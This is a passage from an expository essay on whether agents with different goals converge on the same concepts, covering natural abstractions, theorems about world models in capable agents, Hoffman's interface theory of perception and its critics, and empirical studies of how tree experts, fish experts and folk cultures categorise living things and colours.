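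After his conversation with Wentworth, Soto considered a similar definition, in which a natural abstraction would be a good summary for most observers and goals on average. He expected "on average" to be the tricky part. The answer depends on how much weight each goal gets, which is the same problem that Watanabe's theorem raises for predicates.

The problem of which predicates to use also remains. Franklin-Hall admits that clustering shows up best if one considers the sort of features scientists use and leaves out contrived ones, and that this restriction is notoriously hard to justify. She takes realism about features for granted, partly because her realist opponents accept it too. Her account is therefore a compromise, in which the features are part of the world and inquirers' aims determine how to group the things that have them.

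*Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) mentions her theory in a survey and argues that theories of this kind pay too little attention to how scientists really classify. She does give a practical reason for consulting imaginary neighbours. Many of them will turn out to be real, because scientists' interests will change. Classifications take a lot of work, so it is better to build ones that future scientists can use. But she recognises that this is a value. Someone who would rather steer later generations towards particular questions could reasonably define natural kinds differently.

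### Goals that arrive late

Future scientists who inherit today's categories will have goals that nobody can now foresee. A single agent can't always foresee its own future goals either, and Wentworth argues from this that some agents must keep far more information than their present goals require.

Wentworth started from "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, two early theorists of control systems. He thought their proof showed much less than the title claims, and in 2021 he offered a repaired version, the Gooder Regulator Theorem. In it, an agent makes an observation X of a system whose state is S, stores some memory M of X, and then loses access to X. It learns which game it is playing, meaning which outcomes will count as good, only after that, and it has to act on M alone.

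Suppose that two observations would lead to different probabilities for the state of the system. If the possible games are varied enough, at least one of them calls for different actions in the two cases. An agent that had stored the same memory for both would play that game worse than it could have. So its memory must distinguish any two observations that give different values of

P(S | X),

and it never needs to distinguish any others. The smallest sufficient memory is therefore equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the states of the system.

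This was the basis of Wentworth's reply when Soto asked why a machine with a goal about the fine arrangement of molecules wouldn't develop concepts that people couldn't follow. Wentworth said that some goals reward general intelligence. In a board game where players don't find out how to win until late, for example, it helps to start by gathering resources and information and building tools with many uses, since these will be useful whatever the winning condition turns out to be. An agent used to such situations will track many abstractions and be able to learn new ones when it needs them. Wentworth thinks people are like this. They ignore most of what surrounds them, but they could learn basically any natural abstraction once they paid attention to it.

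Soto restated the reply in terms of senses. People can't see infrared light, but they can build thermal cameras. As agents extend what they can detect, the particular senses and goals they started with should matter less. By the same reasoning, a bat clever enough to build a camera could learn the colour of the moth's wings. Soto found this reasonable but said he would like more quantitative arguments.

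The theorem supports Wentworth less than it seems to, because an agent that prepares for every possible game keeps all the information about the system and so doesn't form concepts in the ordinary sense. Real agents have limited capacity and must choose a coarse summary before they know the goal, so what matters is which summary they choose.

In a simple example, an agent sees three bits but can store only one. It will later have to report one of the three, each equally likely, and doesn't yet know which. The table gives its chance of being right, first when the bits are independent and fair, and then when they are reports of the same coin flip from three witnesses, each right 90% of the time.

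| What the agent stores | Three independent bits | Three witnesses to one coin |
|---|---|---|
| The first bit | 67% | 88% |
| The majority of the three | 75% | 91% |
| The majority after reversing the third bit | 75% | 85% |

Uncertainty about the goal does make a difference. An agent that knew it would have to report the first bit would store that bit, while an uncertain agent does better storing the majority, which is not the answer to any of its possible tasks. But if the bits are independent, reversing the third before taking the majority works equally well, and the two majorities share no information. Two agents with the same uncertainty about their task and the same amount of memory could therefore end up with unrelated concepts. This can't happen with the witnesses, where the plain majority beats every other one-bit summary because something in the world, the coin, has affected all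 three reports.

The likelihood of each goal matters too. If the agent will have to report the first of three independent bits 60% of the time, and each of the others 20%, it should store the first bit after all, since that raises its chance of being right to 80%. Agents with general goals form the same concepts when the world has enough common causes and the agents expect roughly similar futures.

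Wentworth also limited his claim to some goals in some environments. It doesn't cover a thermostat, for example, because a thermostat never learns its goal late. And an agent that could learn a concept may not have it. A botanist could learn in an afternoon to sort wood by how hard it is to cut. That is a good reason to expect that the botanist and the carpenter can understand each other, but it is weak evidence of how the botanist sorts trees now.

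### What a capable agent must know

More recent theorems replace Wentworth's games with conditions on how well an agent performs. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, of Google DeepMind, proved the first in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They showed that an agent that keeps doing well when its environment changes must have learned what causes what.

Suppose someone decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and getting wet is five times as bad for them as carrying it. They should then carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. You want to find out what they believe about the weather by watching only what they do. You tell them that you will leave the weather alone with probability q and otherwise force it to stay dry. As you raise q from zero, they start carrying the umbrella at q = 0.5. At that point half their estimate of the chance of rain must equal 20%,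 so they put the chance of rain at 40%. You can then repeat this while forcing the sky to be cloudy. If they switch at a different value of q, they believe clouds affect rain.

The general proof also works by recovering the probabilities and causal links from the points at which the agent's best decision changes. It assumes that no single decision is best in all circumstances, and that the decision affects the agent's payoff but not the rest of the environment, as with an umbrella. It also excludes rare coincidences, such as two causes that cancel exactly. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its errors shrink as the agent performs better. The agent has to cope with a huge variety of changes, which is a severe requirement.

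The model also covers only what affects the payoff. Someone who cares about staying dry must know about clouds and rain, but could be wrong about the price of wheat. An agent with another payoff might need to understand an entirely different part of the world. If both agents are robust, each will be right about the causes of what it cares about, and their models will overlap as far as those causes do.

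Richens, David Abel and colleagues removed this restriction in *General agents need world models* (2025) by considering agents that can pursue many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe all of them and reach any one from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, and the agent achieves it at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

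Imagine a lever that releases food with some probability p when the agent pulls it. You offer the agent a choice of goals: either food appears on at most k of n pulls, or it appears on more than k. One of these has a probability of at least a half, so a competent agent will never choose one whose probability is below (1 − δ)/2. When k is far below pn, it must choose "more than k", and when k is far above, it must choose "at most k". The point at which it switches therefore gives an estimate of p. The theorem guarantees that the error is no greater than

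√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If p is 0.3 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the estimate is within 0.07 for goals of a hundred steps, and within 0.007 for goals of ten thousand. An agent that is good at long tasks must behave as if it knew how its environment works in some detail. (Its behaviour doesn't reveal how it stores this knowledge. An enormous table listing the right action for every case would pass the test.)

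However, the same paper proves that if an agent is only good at reaching goals on the very next step, its choices put no useful limit on what the probabilities are. Such an agent needs to know which of two levers is more likely to work, but not how likely either is, so it will make the same choice whether the levers work 90% and 20% of the time or 30% and 20%. Similarly, a thermostat can turn the heating on when the room is cold without any information about how fast the room warms up. This fits Wentworth's proviso that a goal must reach far enough into the environment, and it means we can't expect every process with a telos to converge on the same concepts.

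Both theorems take the variables as given. In the first, the theorist lists the quantities that can change, such as clouds and rain. In the second, the list of states comes with the environment. The proofs show that the agent must have the right probabilities and causal links for the items on the list, but not that it would have drawn up the same list.

A shower illustrates the difference. You can describe it by its hot flow and cold flow, or by its total flow and temperature, and either pair determines the other. Older showers have separate hot and cold taps, while many newer ones have one control for total flow and another for temperature. The theorems imply that a capable bather's behaviour will contain an accurate model of whichever pair the theorist writes down. So a plumber and a bather who can both get the shower to do whatever they want must agree about how it behaves, although one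 may think in terms of hot and cold flow and the other in terms of temperature.

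## Does natural selection favour accurate categories?

The distinctions an animal makes come from its ancestors' successes and failures, not from a list of variables given in advance. The appeal to survival therefore works only if selection favours distinctions that follow the structure of the world, and not just any that help the animal survive and reproduce.

### Quine's sense of similarity

Quine (1969) asked in *Natural Kinds* why people expect the next emerald to be green and not grue, when every emerald examined so far has been both. He answered that people are born with a sense of which things are alike. Someone rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond again to a pink ellipse sooner than to a blue triangle. Without some such bias, nobody could learn from experience.

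This inborn sense of similarity is unlikely to fit nature by luck, and Quine explained the fit by natural selection. Creatures whose expectations were usually wrong tended to die before reproducing, so the survivors group things in ways that support fairly good predictions. If this is right, selection has supplied the weights that Watanabe's theorem leaves open.

But Quine thought that selection gave people only their first standards of similarity, which were good enough for foraging. Colour strongly affects how alike things look to people, and it helps them find food, but it matters little in physics. He thought that a person's standards change and multiply with age, and that scientists eventually replace them with more objective ones drawn from theory. Even his modest claim about selection has a gap, because wrong expectations don't harm an animal when they concern things that don't affect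 it.

### Frogs and salt water

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, thinks the gap is fatal. Hoffman (2009), in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, denies that perception aims to estimate true properties of the world, or that categorisation aims to classify its structure. He compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue icon lets the user open or delete a document, but the document isn't blue, and the icon's position on the screen doesn't correspond to the document's position on the disk. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions*, add that the desktop is useful because it hides the computer's workings, which saves the user time and effort.

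One of Hoffman's examples is an Australian jewel beetle. The males try to mate with brown beer bottles, which have much the same colour and shine as a female's wing cases. Approaching shiny brown things was a good rule until people started dropping bottles. (Whether the beetle *perceives* anything wrongly is debatable, since the bottle really is shiny and brown.)

An example shows how selection could favour categories that don't preserve the order of things in the world. Frogs of some species lay their eggs in pools whose saltiness runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally common. The payoff for the eggs rises steadily from 0 in fresh water to 100 at a saltiness of 50, then falls steadily to 0 in the saltiest pools. A frog has only two percepts and must choose between two pools picked at random.

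Suppose one frog's percepts split the pools by quantity, below 50 and above 50. Both groups have an average payoff of 50, so the percepts are no help in choosing, and the frog does no better than if it had picked a pool blindly. Another frog has one percept for pools between 25 and 75 and another for pools at either extreme. Its groups have average payoffs of 75 and 25. At least one of the two pools will be in the middle group three times out of four, so the frog can expect

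¾ × 75 + ¼ × 25 = 62.5.

This frog can't tell fresh water from brine, but it will leave more descendants.

Hoffman and his colleagues call a perceptual system *veridical*, or truthful, if it preserves the order of the world. Here, that means each percept covers one unbroken range of saltiness. A frog with unbroken ranges can get at most about 56, by splitting at 25 or at 75. They call a system that follows payoffs at the expense of order a *strict interface*.

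### Fitness beats truth

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which reached its final form in 2021, turned this line of thought into a theorem. In their model the world is in some state w, and a fixed map from states to percepts gives the organism a percept x. A fitness function f gives the payoff of each state. Two strategies compete for territories. An organism with the Truth strategy works out the single most probable state behind each percept and chooses the percept whose state has the highest payoff. An organism with the Fitness-only strategy averages the payoff over all the states that might lie behind a percept,

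F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x),

and chooses the percept with the highest average.

In their numerical example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3, and the best is rare. The organism can detect two signals, such as smells. The first smell most likely comes from the food worth 4, and the second from the food worth 3. The Truth strategist therefore chooses the first smell and gets 5 on average. The Fitness-only strategist chooses the second, which has an average payoff of 6.6 because it comes from the best food one time in five, compared with one in thirteen for the first.

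No strategy can beat choosing the highest average payoff, so it is no surprise that Fitness-only never has the lower expected payoff. The theorem is about how often it dominates outright. In the 2017 version, if someone draws the fitness function and the prior probabilities at random from all the possible ones, the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least

(n − 3)/(n − 1),

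where n is the number of percepts. That is a half for five percepts and 98% for a hundred and one.

The theorem is poor evidence about categories because both strategists have the same ones. They map states to percepts in the same way and differ only in their decision rules. The Truth strategist resembles someone who finds a mushroom that is 60% likely to be edible and 40% likely to be deadly, and eats it because "edible" is the best guess. This person uses their knowledge of mushrooms badly, but that doesn't show the knowledge isn't worth having. The frog example supports Hoffman's point about categories much better than the theorem does.

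The 98% figure also depends largely on giving every possibility equal weight, as Watanabe's result about predicates does. It counts all fitness functions, including ones that jump wildly from one state to the next. The proof treats the two strategists' favourite percepts as independent, but they are closely related when the payoff is smooth. If a frog's percept covers pools from 40 to 50 and the most common of these is 46, the payoff at 46 is a good guide to the average for the whole group. And if each percept corresponded to exactly one state, the two strategies would always agree, however many percepts there were.

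Prakash and colleagues consider the objection that real fitness functions change. They answer that both strategists face the same function at any given moment, so the comparison has the same result. That is correct, but the Fitness-only organism needs extra information when payoffs change. While payoffs stay the same, selection can give an animal a fixed liking for each smell, and the animal needs no information about foods. When payoffs change, it has to work out F(x) again, which requires P(w | x), the probability of each state of the world given what it senses. Wentworth's theorem about goals that arrive late reached the same quantity by a different route.

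Hoffman's argument may also undermine itself. Biologists learned about organisms and DNA by looking at them, so anyone who distrusts perception should presumably distrust evolutionary theory too. Hoffman and Prakash (2014), in *Objects of Consciousness*, reply that the core of the theory is an abstract procedure of variation, selection and retention, which could operate in a world with no physical objects. But this procedure doesn't specify the payoffs, and the case for interfaces needs payoffs that are highest at intermediate amounts of a resource. Prakash and colleagues argue that such payoffs are common, but their evidence, that an animal can die of too much water, salt or oxygen as well as too little, comes from watching animals.

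Checking a frog's percepts with a salt meter would meet a similar reply. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020) treats physical measurements as further products of human perception, so if a meter and an eye agree, only two kinds of experience agree. This objection is hard to refute, but it applies equally to the measurements that show how salt affects eggs. The dispute about categories is easier to settle if both sides accept that the pools contain salt and ask which ways of grouping them natural selection would favour.

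### A nose with two jobs

The philosopher Manolo Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, accepts the rules of Hoffman's games but changes one thing about the situation. In the original game, an animal senses a quantity between 0 and 1, turns it into one of four signals, and uses the signals to choose among three resources. Hoffman is right about this game when the payoff is a bell curve with its peak in the middle, since the best interface earns 0.67 on average and the best order-preserving signals earn 0.48.

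Martínez then models a problem that bark beetles face. Many species choose a tree to breed in by its smell and bark colour together, and neither is enough by itself. In his model, the best dark-barked trees have a weak smell of 0.2 and the best light-barked trees have a strong smell of 0.8. Both kinds of bark are equally common, and the beetle can see which kind a tree has. An interface that suits light bark fails on dark bark, so its overall payoff is about 0.40. An interface fitted to both payoff curves at once gets 0.44. Signals that preserve only the order of smells, from weak to strong, get 0.66, because the beetle can look for the weakest smell on dark bark and the strongest on light bark.

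The part of the beetle that processes smells can't determine how useful a tree is, because that also depends on the bark. The best it can do is pass on the strength of the smell to whatever part combines smell with sight, where the choice can be made. This works better than an interface once the two peaks are more than about 0.15 apart, which is the standard deviation of each curve. When the curves mostly overlap, an interface works better.

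The payoff curves are invented, so the model is not evidence about what real beetles smell. But it does refute the claim that truthful perception survives only when payoffs rise or fall steadily with the quantity perceived. The beetle has just one goal, a good tree, but the result depends on its sense of smell having to serve two different decisions.

### A hungry frog

The same thing happens to the frogs if they also have to eat. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) imagine that the frogs feed on fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. Let the payoff from feeding fall steadily from 100 in the freshest pools to 0 in the saltiest. A frog is hungry half the time and ready to lay the other half. It knows which state it is in, but has the same two percepts in both. The table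 gives its expected payoff when it chooses between two random pools.

| The frog's two percepts | Laying eggs | Feeding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50, above 50 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| Between 25 and 75, outside that range | 62.5 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Below 33, above 33 | 55.6 | 61.1 | **58.3** |

The interface that works so well for laying eggs is useless for finding food. The best compromise is to split the pools about a third of the way up the saltiness scale. No other pair of percepts has a higher average payoff, even if a percept can cover separate ranges of saltiness. A frog with both needs should therefore have percepts that preserve the order of saltiness, even though selection has never favoured it for accuracy.

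But the extra goal has to be different enough. If the larvae did best at a saltiness of 20, the two goals would overlap a good deal, and the best pair of percepts would again be an interface, with pools from about 14 to 69 in one group and both extremes in the other.

### Two thousand payoffs

Berke and colleagues found that varied goals favour perception that preserves the order of resources, even in simulations that excluded all steadily falling payoffs, which might seem to make the case for realism too easy. They used eleven resources in a fixed order and gave each simulated animal two percepts, red and green. An animal's perceptual system assigns a colour to each resource, and counts as veridical if all the reds are on one side and all the greens on the other. About 99% of the possible systems fail this test, so a population that starts at random is almost entirely non-veridical, and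 most mutations also favour non-veridical systems.

Each simulation started with 1,000 animals. In every generation, the animals made 100 choices among two to eleven resources. Each choice had its own payoff function, drawn from a fixed pool, and the animal always knew which function applied. It worked out whether red or green resources had the higher average payoff under that function and took one of that colour. It couldn't change which resources looked red. Animals then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, and each resource had a one in a thousand chance of looking a different colour to the offspring. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each pool size.

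| Payoff functions in the pool | Simulations in which a veridical system became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With a single payoff function, they reproduced Hoffman's result. Even the 8% were mostly accidents in which the best resources happened to lie near one end. The researchers drew the payoff functions at random, so many were nearly the same, which makes it look as if an animal would need hundreds of goals before accuracy helped. Two goals are enough if they differ enough. In another set of simulations, the researchers used only two functions and varied how much the areas under their curves overlapped. Veridical systems won about 10% of the time when the overlap was above 99%, 91% of the time when it was around 50%, and every time when it was around 10%.

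These results hold only if perception can't change with the goal. A frog whose percepts switched between laying and feeding could get 62.5 on both tasks, better than any fixed pair. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception is inflexible. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines continue to look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Some psychologists have reported that goals and burdens affect perception, such as hills looking steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but that effect disappeared when experimenters gave participants another reason for wearing the backpack. Berke and colleagues admit that the question is controversial and make their conclusion conditional on perception being inflexible.

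Concepts are a harder case than percepts because people can switch concepts, as the carpenter does between the timber supplier and the bench. The simulations therefore give more reason to expect people to detect the same differences than to group things in the same way. This shared ability still matters, because people can only form concepts from differences they can detect.

The simulations also cover the case of many percepts only in outline. Berke and colleagues point out that an animal with as many dimensions of perception as tasks could devote one to each, and all of them could be interfaces. They expect accuracy to win only when tasks far outnumber dimensions. They also assume that similar resources have similar payoffs. If payoffs varied randomly between resources, no perceptual system would have an advantage over any other.

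Finally, "veridical" is a weak standard here, because it requires unbroken groups but leaves open where the boundary goes. The hungry frog's boundary was at 33 because of what eggs and larvae need. In the simulations with 2,000 payoff functions, most animals put the boundary in the middle, presumably because the functions' peaks were spread evenly over the whole range. Animals whose needs clustered at the low end would probably put it lower. So two species that each have varied goals can respect the same order in the world and still form different categories.

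### Which distinctions survive

In *Varieties of Perceptual Truth and Their Possible Evolutionary Roots* (2014), the psychologist Shimon Edelman accepts that percepts need not resemble objects, but argues that they can be truthful about relations between objects, and that selection should favour this. For example, a frog's sensation of brine need not resemble salt at all, as long as pools that differ more in salt also feel more different to the frog.

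Space is a good candidate for relations of this sort. In *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, a study of bees and bats, Worden (2024) distinguishes problems that an animal can solve with shortcuts from problems that require an accurate internal model, and puts visual perception in the second group. Position might be special because an animal uses the same information for several tasks. A bee uses the location of a flower to approach it, to avoid the spider beside it and to find the way home, and a distortion that helped with one of these tasks would tend to spoil the others.

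Dalla Riva (2026) gives a more general answer in *Between Interface and Truth*, a mathematical preprint not yet peer reviewed. It considers organisms that use one fixed encoding of the world for a range of tasks. Dalla Riva proves that selection favours an encoding that keeps exactly the distinctions the tasks require, as far as the organism's capacity allows. The best encoding separates two states of the world if some task that actually comes up requires treating them differently, but the organism can ignore any difference that affects none of its tasks without losing fitness.

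For a frog that only lays eggs, pools at 30 and 70 are equally good, so even a frog with unlimited percepts gains nothing by telling them apart. If the frog also has to feed, the pool at 30 is worth more than twice as much as the pool at 70, and the best encoding separates them. The theory predicts Hoffman's interfaces when there is a single task, and it predicts that an organism keeps more of the distinctions that exist in the world as its tasks become more diverse.

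This claim is much more precise than the 2023 comment's claim about survival, and it gives survival a smaller role. Berke and colleagues suggest that a dung beetle may have only one goal for its ball of dung, in which case the interface theory may be about right for the beetle. The beetle's ancestors, like the tapeworm's, survived without most of the distinctions people make.

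## How far human categories follow human purposes

A frog and a tapeworm differ in both their senses and their needs, so it is hard to tell which difference makes them sort the world differently. People are easier to compare because they have nearly the same eyes, ears and brains but spend their days doing very different things. If purposes strongly shape concepts, people with different jobs should group the same things differently.

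### Tree experts in Chicago

In 1997 Douglas Medin, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Scott Atran tested this with 24 people from the Chicago area who worked with trees. Five were taxonomists, working mainly in research and education. Nine were landscapers, and ten were park maintenance workers, who plant and prune trees, treat their diseases and remove dead ones. The researchers gave them cards with the names of 48 local species and asked them to sort the trees that "go together by nature" into as many groups as they liked. They then combined their groups into larger ones, divided them into smaller ones, and explained each.

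*Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) reports that the taxonomists made no groups based on use, and that their sortings had a correlation of 0.97 with scientific classification, where 1 would be a perfect match. The landscapers made the most groups based on use, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers' main group of this kind was weed trees, which tend to grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep.

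The imaginary landscaper with the four trees has real counterparts. But across all the experts, most groups were based on botany or the form of the tree, and a statistical test showed that the 24 broadly agreed about which trees were alike. The instructions may have contributed to this, since a landscaper who hears "by nature" may set aside some of the groups they use at work. The shade trees are good evidence that purposes matter because they turned up despite the instructions, but the overall agreement is a poor guide to how landscapers think when choosing a tree.

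The researchers also asked which trees were likely to share an unfamiliar biological property, such as a new disease. Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999) report in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize* that the landscapers answered using botanical groups instead of their own groups based on use. The maintenance workers used much the same groups for both tasks. Solomon and colleagues suspect that the landscapers would have returned to their own groups for a question about landscaping, such as whether a red oak would shade a house that a sugar maple shades.

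Both sides of the dispute can cite the landscapers as evidence. The landscapers chose their concepts to suit the question, as the telos argument predicts. But when asked a biological question about disease, they chose the taxonomists' concepts over the ones from their own job. For that question, the relations between the trees determined which groups were useful.

However, experts don't reason about disease from botanical groups alone. Julia Proffitt, Coley and Medin later told American tree experts about two pairs of species, each pair with a different new disease, and asked which disease was more likely to affect all trees. The experts didn't favour the disease of the less closely related pair. Someone reasoning only from classification should choose it, because a disease that infects both an oak and a pine can presumably infect many other species.

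### What makes a good tree

Purposes can also change which members of a category people regard as the best examples, without moving the category's boundaries. Lynch and colleagues asked 20 undergraduates and the same 24 experts to rate how good an example of a tree each of the 48 species was. The experts favoured very tall trees and marked down weed trees, whereas many psychologists would have expected the best examples to be average trees, the ones most similar to the rest. The table shows how strongly the experts' ratings correlated with height and weediness when other factors were held constant.

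| Experts | Height | Weediness |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance workers | 0.26 | −0.55 |
| Landscapers | 0.57 | −0.45 |
| Taxonomists | 0.60 | −0.50 |

People who clear up after trees have an obvious reason to dislike weedy ones, but the taxonomists, who had never sorted trees by weediness, marked them down about as much. Lynch and colleagues also couldn't find a goal that explained the preference for height. Tall trees give more shade, but the experts rarely mentioned shade. Height may matter simply because it distinguishes trees from shrubs. The ratings of any two groups of experts correlated at between 0.75 and 0.81, so differences in occupation had a fairly modest effect.

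The undergraduates' ratings depended almost entirely on how familiar they were with a species. One exception was the Amur maple. Few of them had heard of it, but they rated it the best example of all, presumably because they had heard of maples.

The weakness of comparing occupations is that people choose them. Someone who already thinks about trees botanically may be more likely to become a taxonomist. An experiment by Brian Ross, which Solomon and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by assigning the purpose. Participants learned to diagnose fictitious diseases from sets of symptoms, then to choose treatments that each depended on only some of those symptoms. Afterwards they diagnosed the diseases more accurately from the symptoms that mattered for treatment than from the others. They also named those symptoms faster and judged them to be more common.

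This is better evidence that using a concept changes it. But the participants only changed how much weight they gave to different symptoms, and the list of diseases stayed the same. In terms of Watanabe's theorem, their goals adjusted weights that their earlier training had already made unequal.

### Oaks and trout

Anthropologists have long argued about whether people classify plants and animals for practical use or out of curiosity. *Cognition, culture and utility* traces the argument back to Bronisław Malinowski, who thought that indigenous knowledge helped people survive, and Claude Lévi-Strauss, who thought that much of it met intellectual needs. In the 1970s Brent Berlin made the second view more precise. He claimed that traditional societies everywhere have a basic stock of categories, such as "oak" and "trout", that correspond roughly to biological genera or species. He called these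 categories *folk generics* and thought that people name them because they are easy to tell apart.

*Folkbotanical classification*, a study of the Napf region of Switzerland, shows how closely folk categories can match scientific ones. Local people distinguished 316 folk generics among plants. Of these, 186 matched a scientific genus, 110 matched a lower rank such as a species, and 20 matched a higher one, as "fern" does. Groups of intermediate size, which included fruit trees and berry bushes, were often based on something other than the plant's form. One would expect people who pick fruit to form groups like these two. So purposes may affect some levels of a classification much more than others.

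*Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) compared students at Northwestern University with Itzaj Maya from the Guatemalan rainforest to find out which level people rely on for reasoning. The Itzaj, whose men farm and hunt in the forest, know a great deal about its plants and animals. The students knew very little about nature. The researchers asked questions such as how likely it is that all fish have a certain enzyme if all trout have it. For the Itzaj, they used local species and unfamiliar diseases.

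In both groups, people were much more confident about inferences to a folk generic, such as from one kind of oak to all oaks, than about inferences to a broader group, such as from oaks to all trees. They were only slightly more confident when the conclusion was narrower than a folk generic. Coley and colleagues hadn't expected this of the students, because in the 1970s Eleanor Rosch had found that Berkeley students listed many features common to all trees but few extra ones for a particular kind such as maple. The Northwestern students apparently expected oaks to share many properties beyond those common to all trees, without knowing what those properties were.

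The two groups live such different lives that it is hard to attribute this agreement to their everyday purposes. But during the experiment they shared the purpose of predicting a hidden property. Like the landscapers, they may group things differently for other tasks.

The students also probably didn't discover the importance of oaks for themselves. Coley and colleagues suggest that they picked it up from language. English speakers call a red oak a kind of oak, but don't routinely call an oak an "oak tree" in the same way, so even someone who can't recognise an oak can learn that the word marks an important level. Atran, Estin and colleagues give more credit to an inborn tendency to assume that every species has a hidden nature that causes its typical features. On either explanation, the agreement is weaker evidence for the realist than two independent discoveries would be. A realist can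 still reply that the language or the inborn tendency plausibly singles out this level because organisms come in species.

Medin and Atran, in *The Native Mind*, attribute folk biology jointly to an evolved way of thinking, the local plants and animals, and culture. In one of their studies, Yukatek Maya children and adults heard about a baby animal that grew up with another species, such as a calf that grew up with pigs. Even the four- and five-year-olds mostly expected it to behave and look like its birth parents, including in ways the children had never heard of. Medin and Atran found much the same tendency in children from the United States and Brazil.

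This belief in hidden natures has led to a claim about purposes that is easy to confuse with the telos argument. David Rose and Shaun Nichols (2019) argue that people often think of a natural kind's essence as a purpose. They found that when people hear about an animal whose appearance or insides have changed, their judgement of what kind of animal it is depends on whether it has kept its purpose. This purpose belongs to the thing in the category, as when someone thinks that bees exist to pollinate flowers, whereas the telos argument is about the purposes of the person who forms the category. A child with no use for bees may still believe that bees are for something, and a beekeeper may sort bees by how much honey they make without believing that bees have a purpose.

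### The same fish

If purposes explain why landscapers and taxonomists sort trees differently, people who do the same things with the same species should sort them alike. Medin, Ross and colleagues tested this in *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish* with Native American and majority-culture fish experts who live in the same part of Wisconsin and fish in much the same ways.

The two groups still sorted the fish differently. Majority-culture experts tended to group them by biological kind or by their value to anglers. Native American experts were more likely to group fish that share a habitat. When the researchers asked how one species affects another, the majority-culture experts tended to think about adult fish, whereas the Native American experts considered the whole life cycle, in which a species may eat the eggs of its own predators. Further experiments suggested that both groups knew much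 the same facts but recalled different ones more easily.

This is hard to explain if people's concepts depend on what they do with things. A defender of the telos argument could say that the groups have different purposes in a broader sense, because they have different ideas about how people should relate to nature. That may be right. But if any difference in outlook counts as a difference in purpose, no study of this kind could find people with the same purposes and different concepts, and the argument loses much of its content.

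### Things to take from a burning house

The purest examples of concepts made for a purpose are *ad hoc categories*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's term for categories that people invent when they need them. For example, children, pets and family heirlooms look like a group only when someone has to decide what to save from a burning house.

Barsalou found two main differences between ad hoc categories and common ones such as "bird" or "furniture". The members of a common category tend to share many features, so something with feathers probably also has wings and a beak. Ad hoc categories cut across these clusters of features. They are also much less established in memory, so seeing a photograph album hardly ever makes someone think "thing to save from a fire" in the way that seeing a robin makes them think "bird".

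People rate some things as better examples of an ad hoc category than others, and these differences are as marked as they are for ordinary categories such as birds. But the ratings have a different basis. Lynch and colleagues cite Barsalou's finding that people rate clothes to wear in the snow by how warm they keep the wearer. A down jacket is an excellent example because it is extremely warm, not because it resembles the other clothes.

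Ideals of this kind also appear in common categories, as with the tall trees. When Atran showed pictures of birds to Itzaj Maya and to students at the University of Michigan, the students thought the "true" birds were small perching ones, which resemble many other birds. The Itzaj chose the wild turkey because it is beautiful and its meat tastes good.

Ad hoc categories, such as things to save from a fire, show that a purpose is enough to create a concept even when the members have almost nothing else in common. They also help explain why the members of most concepts have more in common. Knowing that something is worth saving from a fire tells you very little else about it, so there is no reason to remember the category after the fire. We should expect this on Franklin-Hall's account, because categories that serve many inquiries should last longer than those that serve one.

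A single purpose that comes up often can be enough to preserve a category. Solomon and colleagues describe a study in which Ross and Gregory Murphy asked people to classify foods. People sorted them into fruit, vegetables and meat, but also into snacks, breakfast foods and health foods. The second set of groups cut across the usual kinds but seemed well established in memory, no doubt because people have breakfast every day. Participants used the kind of food to predict whether something was sweet or gave energy, and the occasion to predict when people would eat it.

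### Colour words

It is hard to quantify how much purposes shape the way people categorise snacks or trees, because nobody has a precise measure of how similar two snacks or two trees are. Colour scientists have such a measure for colours, which has helped researchers separate the effects of people's eyes on colour categories from the effects of their needs.

Languages differ widely in how many basic colour words they have, but they divide up colours in similar ways. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) explains both facts with the information bottleneck, which compresses a signal while keeping what matters for some target. In the paper's model, a speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word for it, and a listener tries to work out the colour from the word. The model represents the speaker's slightly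 vague idea of the colour as a probability distribution centred on the true colour, in a space where distances correspond roughly to how different colours look to people (*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, 2023).

Let M be the speaker's idea, W the word and U the colour. An efficient language minimises

I(M;W) − β I(W;U).

The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary and the second is its accuracy. As before, β sets the trade-off between them, so each value of β has its own ideal way to name colours.

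Zaslavsky and colleagues compared these ideal systems with real ones, mainly from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 unwritten languages named 330 coloured chips. The real systems were close to the best possible trade-off, and the researchers could reproduce much of the variation between languages by changing only β. As β increases, the ideal system gains new categories at specific values. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) notes that the order in which they appear roughly matches the one Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 for how languages gain colour words. The paper also applies the same method to names for animals and household objects.

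The 2023 paper is about how languages could become efficient without anyone planning it. Its simulated speakers learned words from earlier speakers and used them to communicate, and they developed efficient systems similar to human ones. Learning alone or communication alone did not produce this result as clearly.

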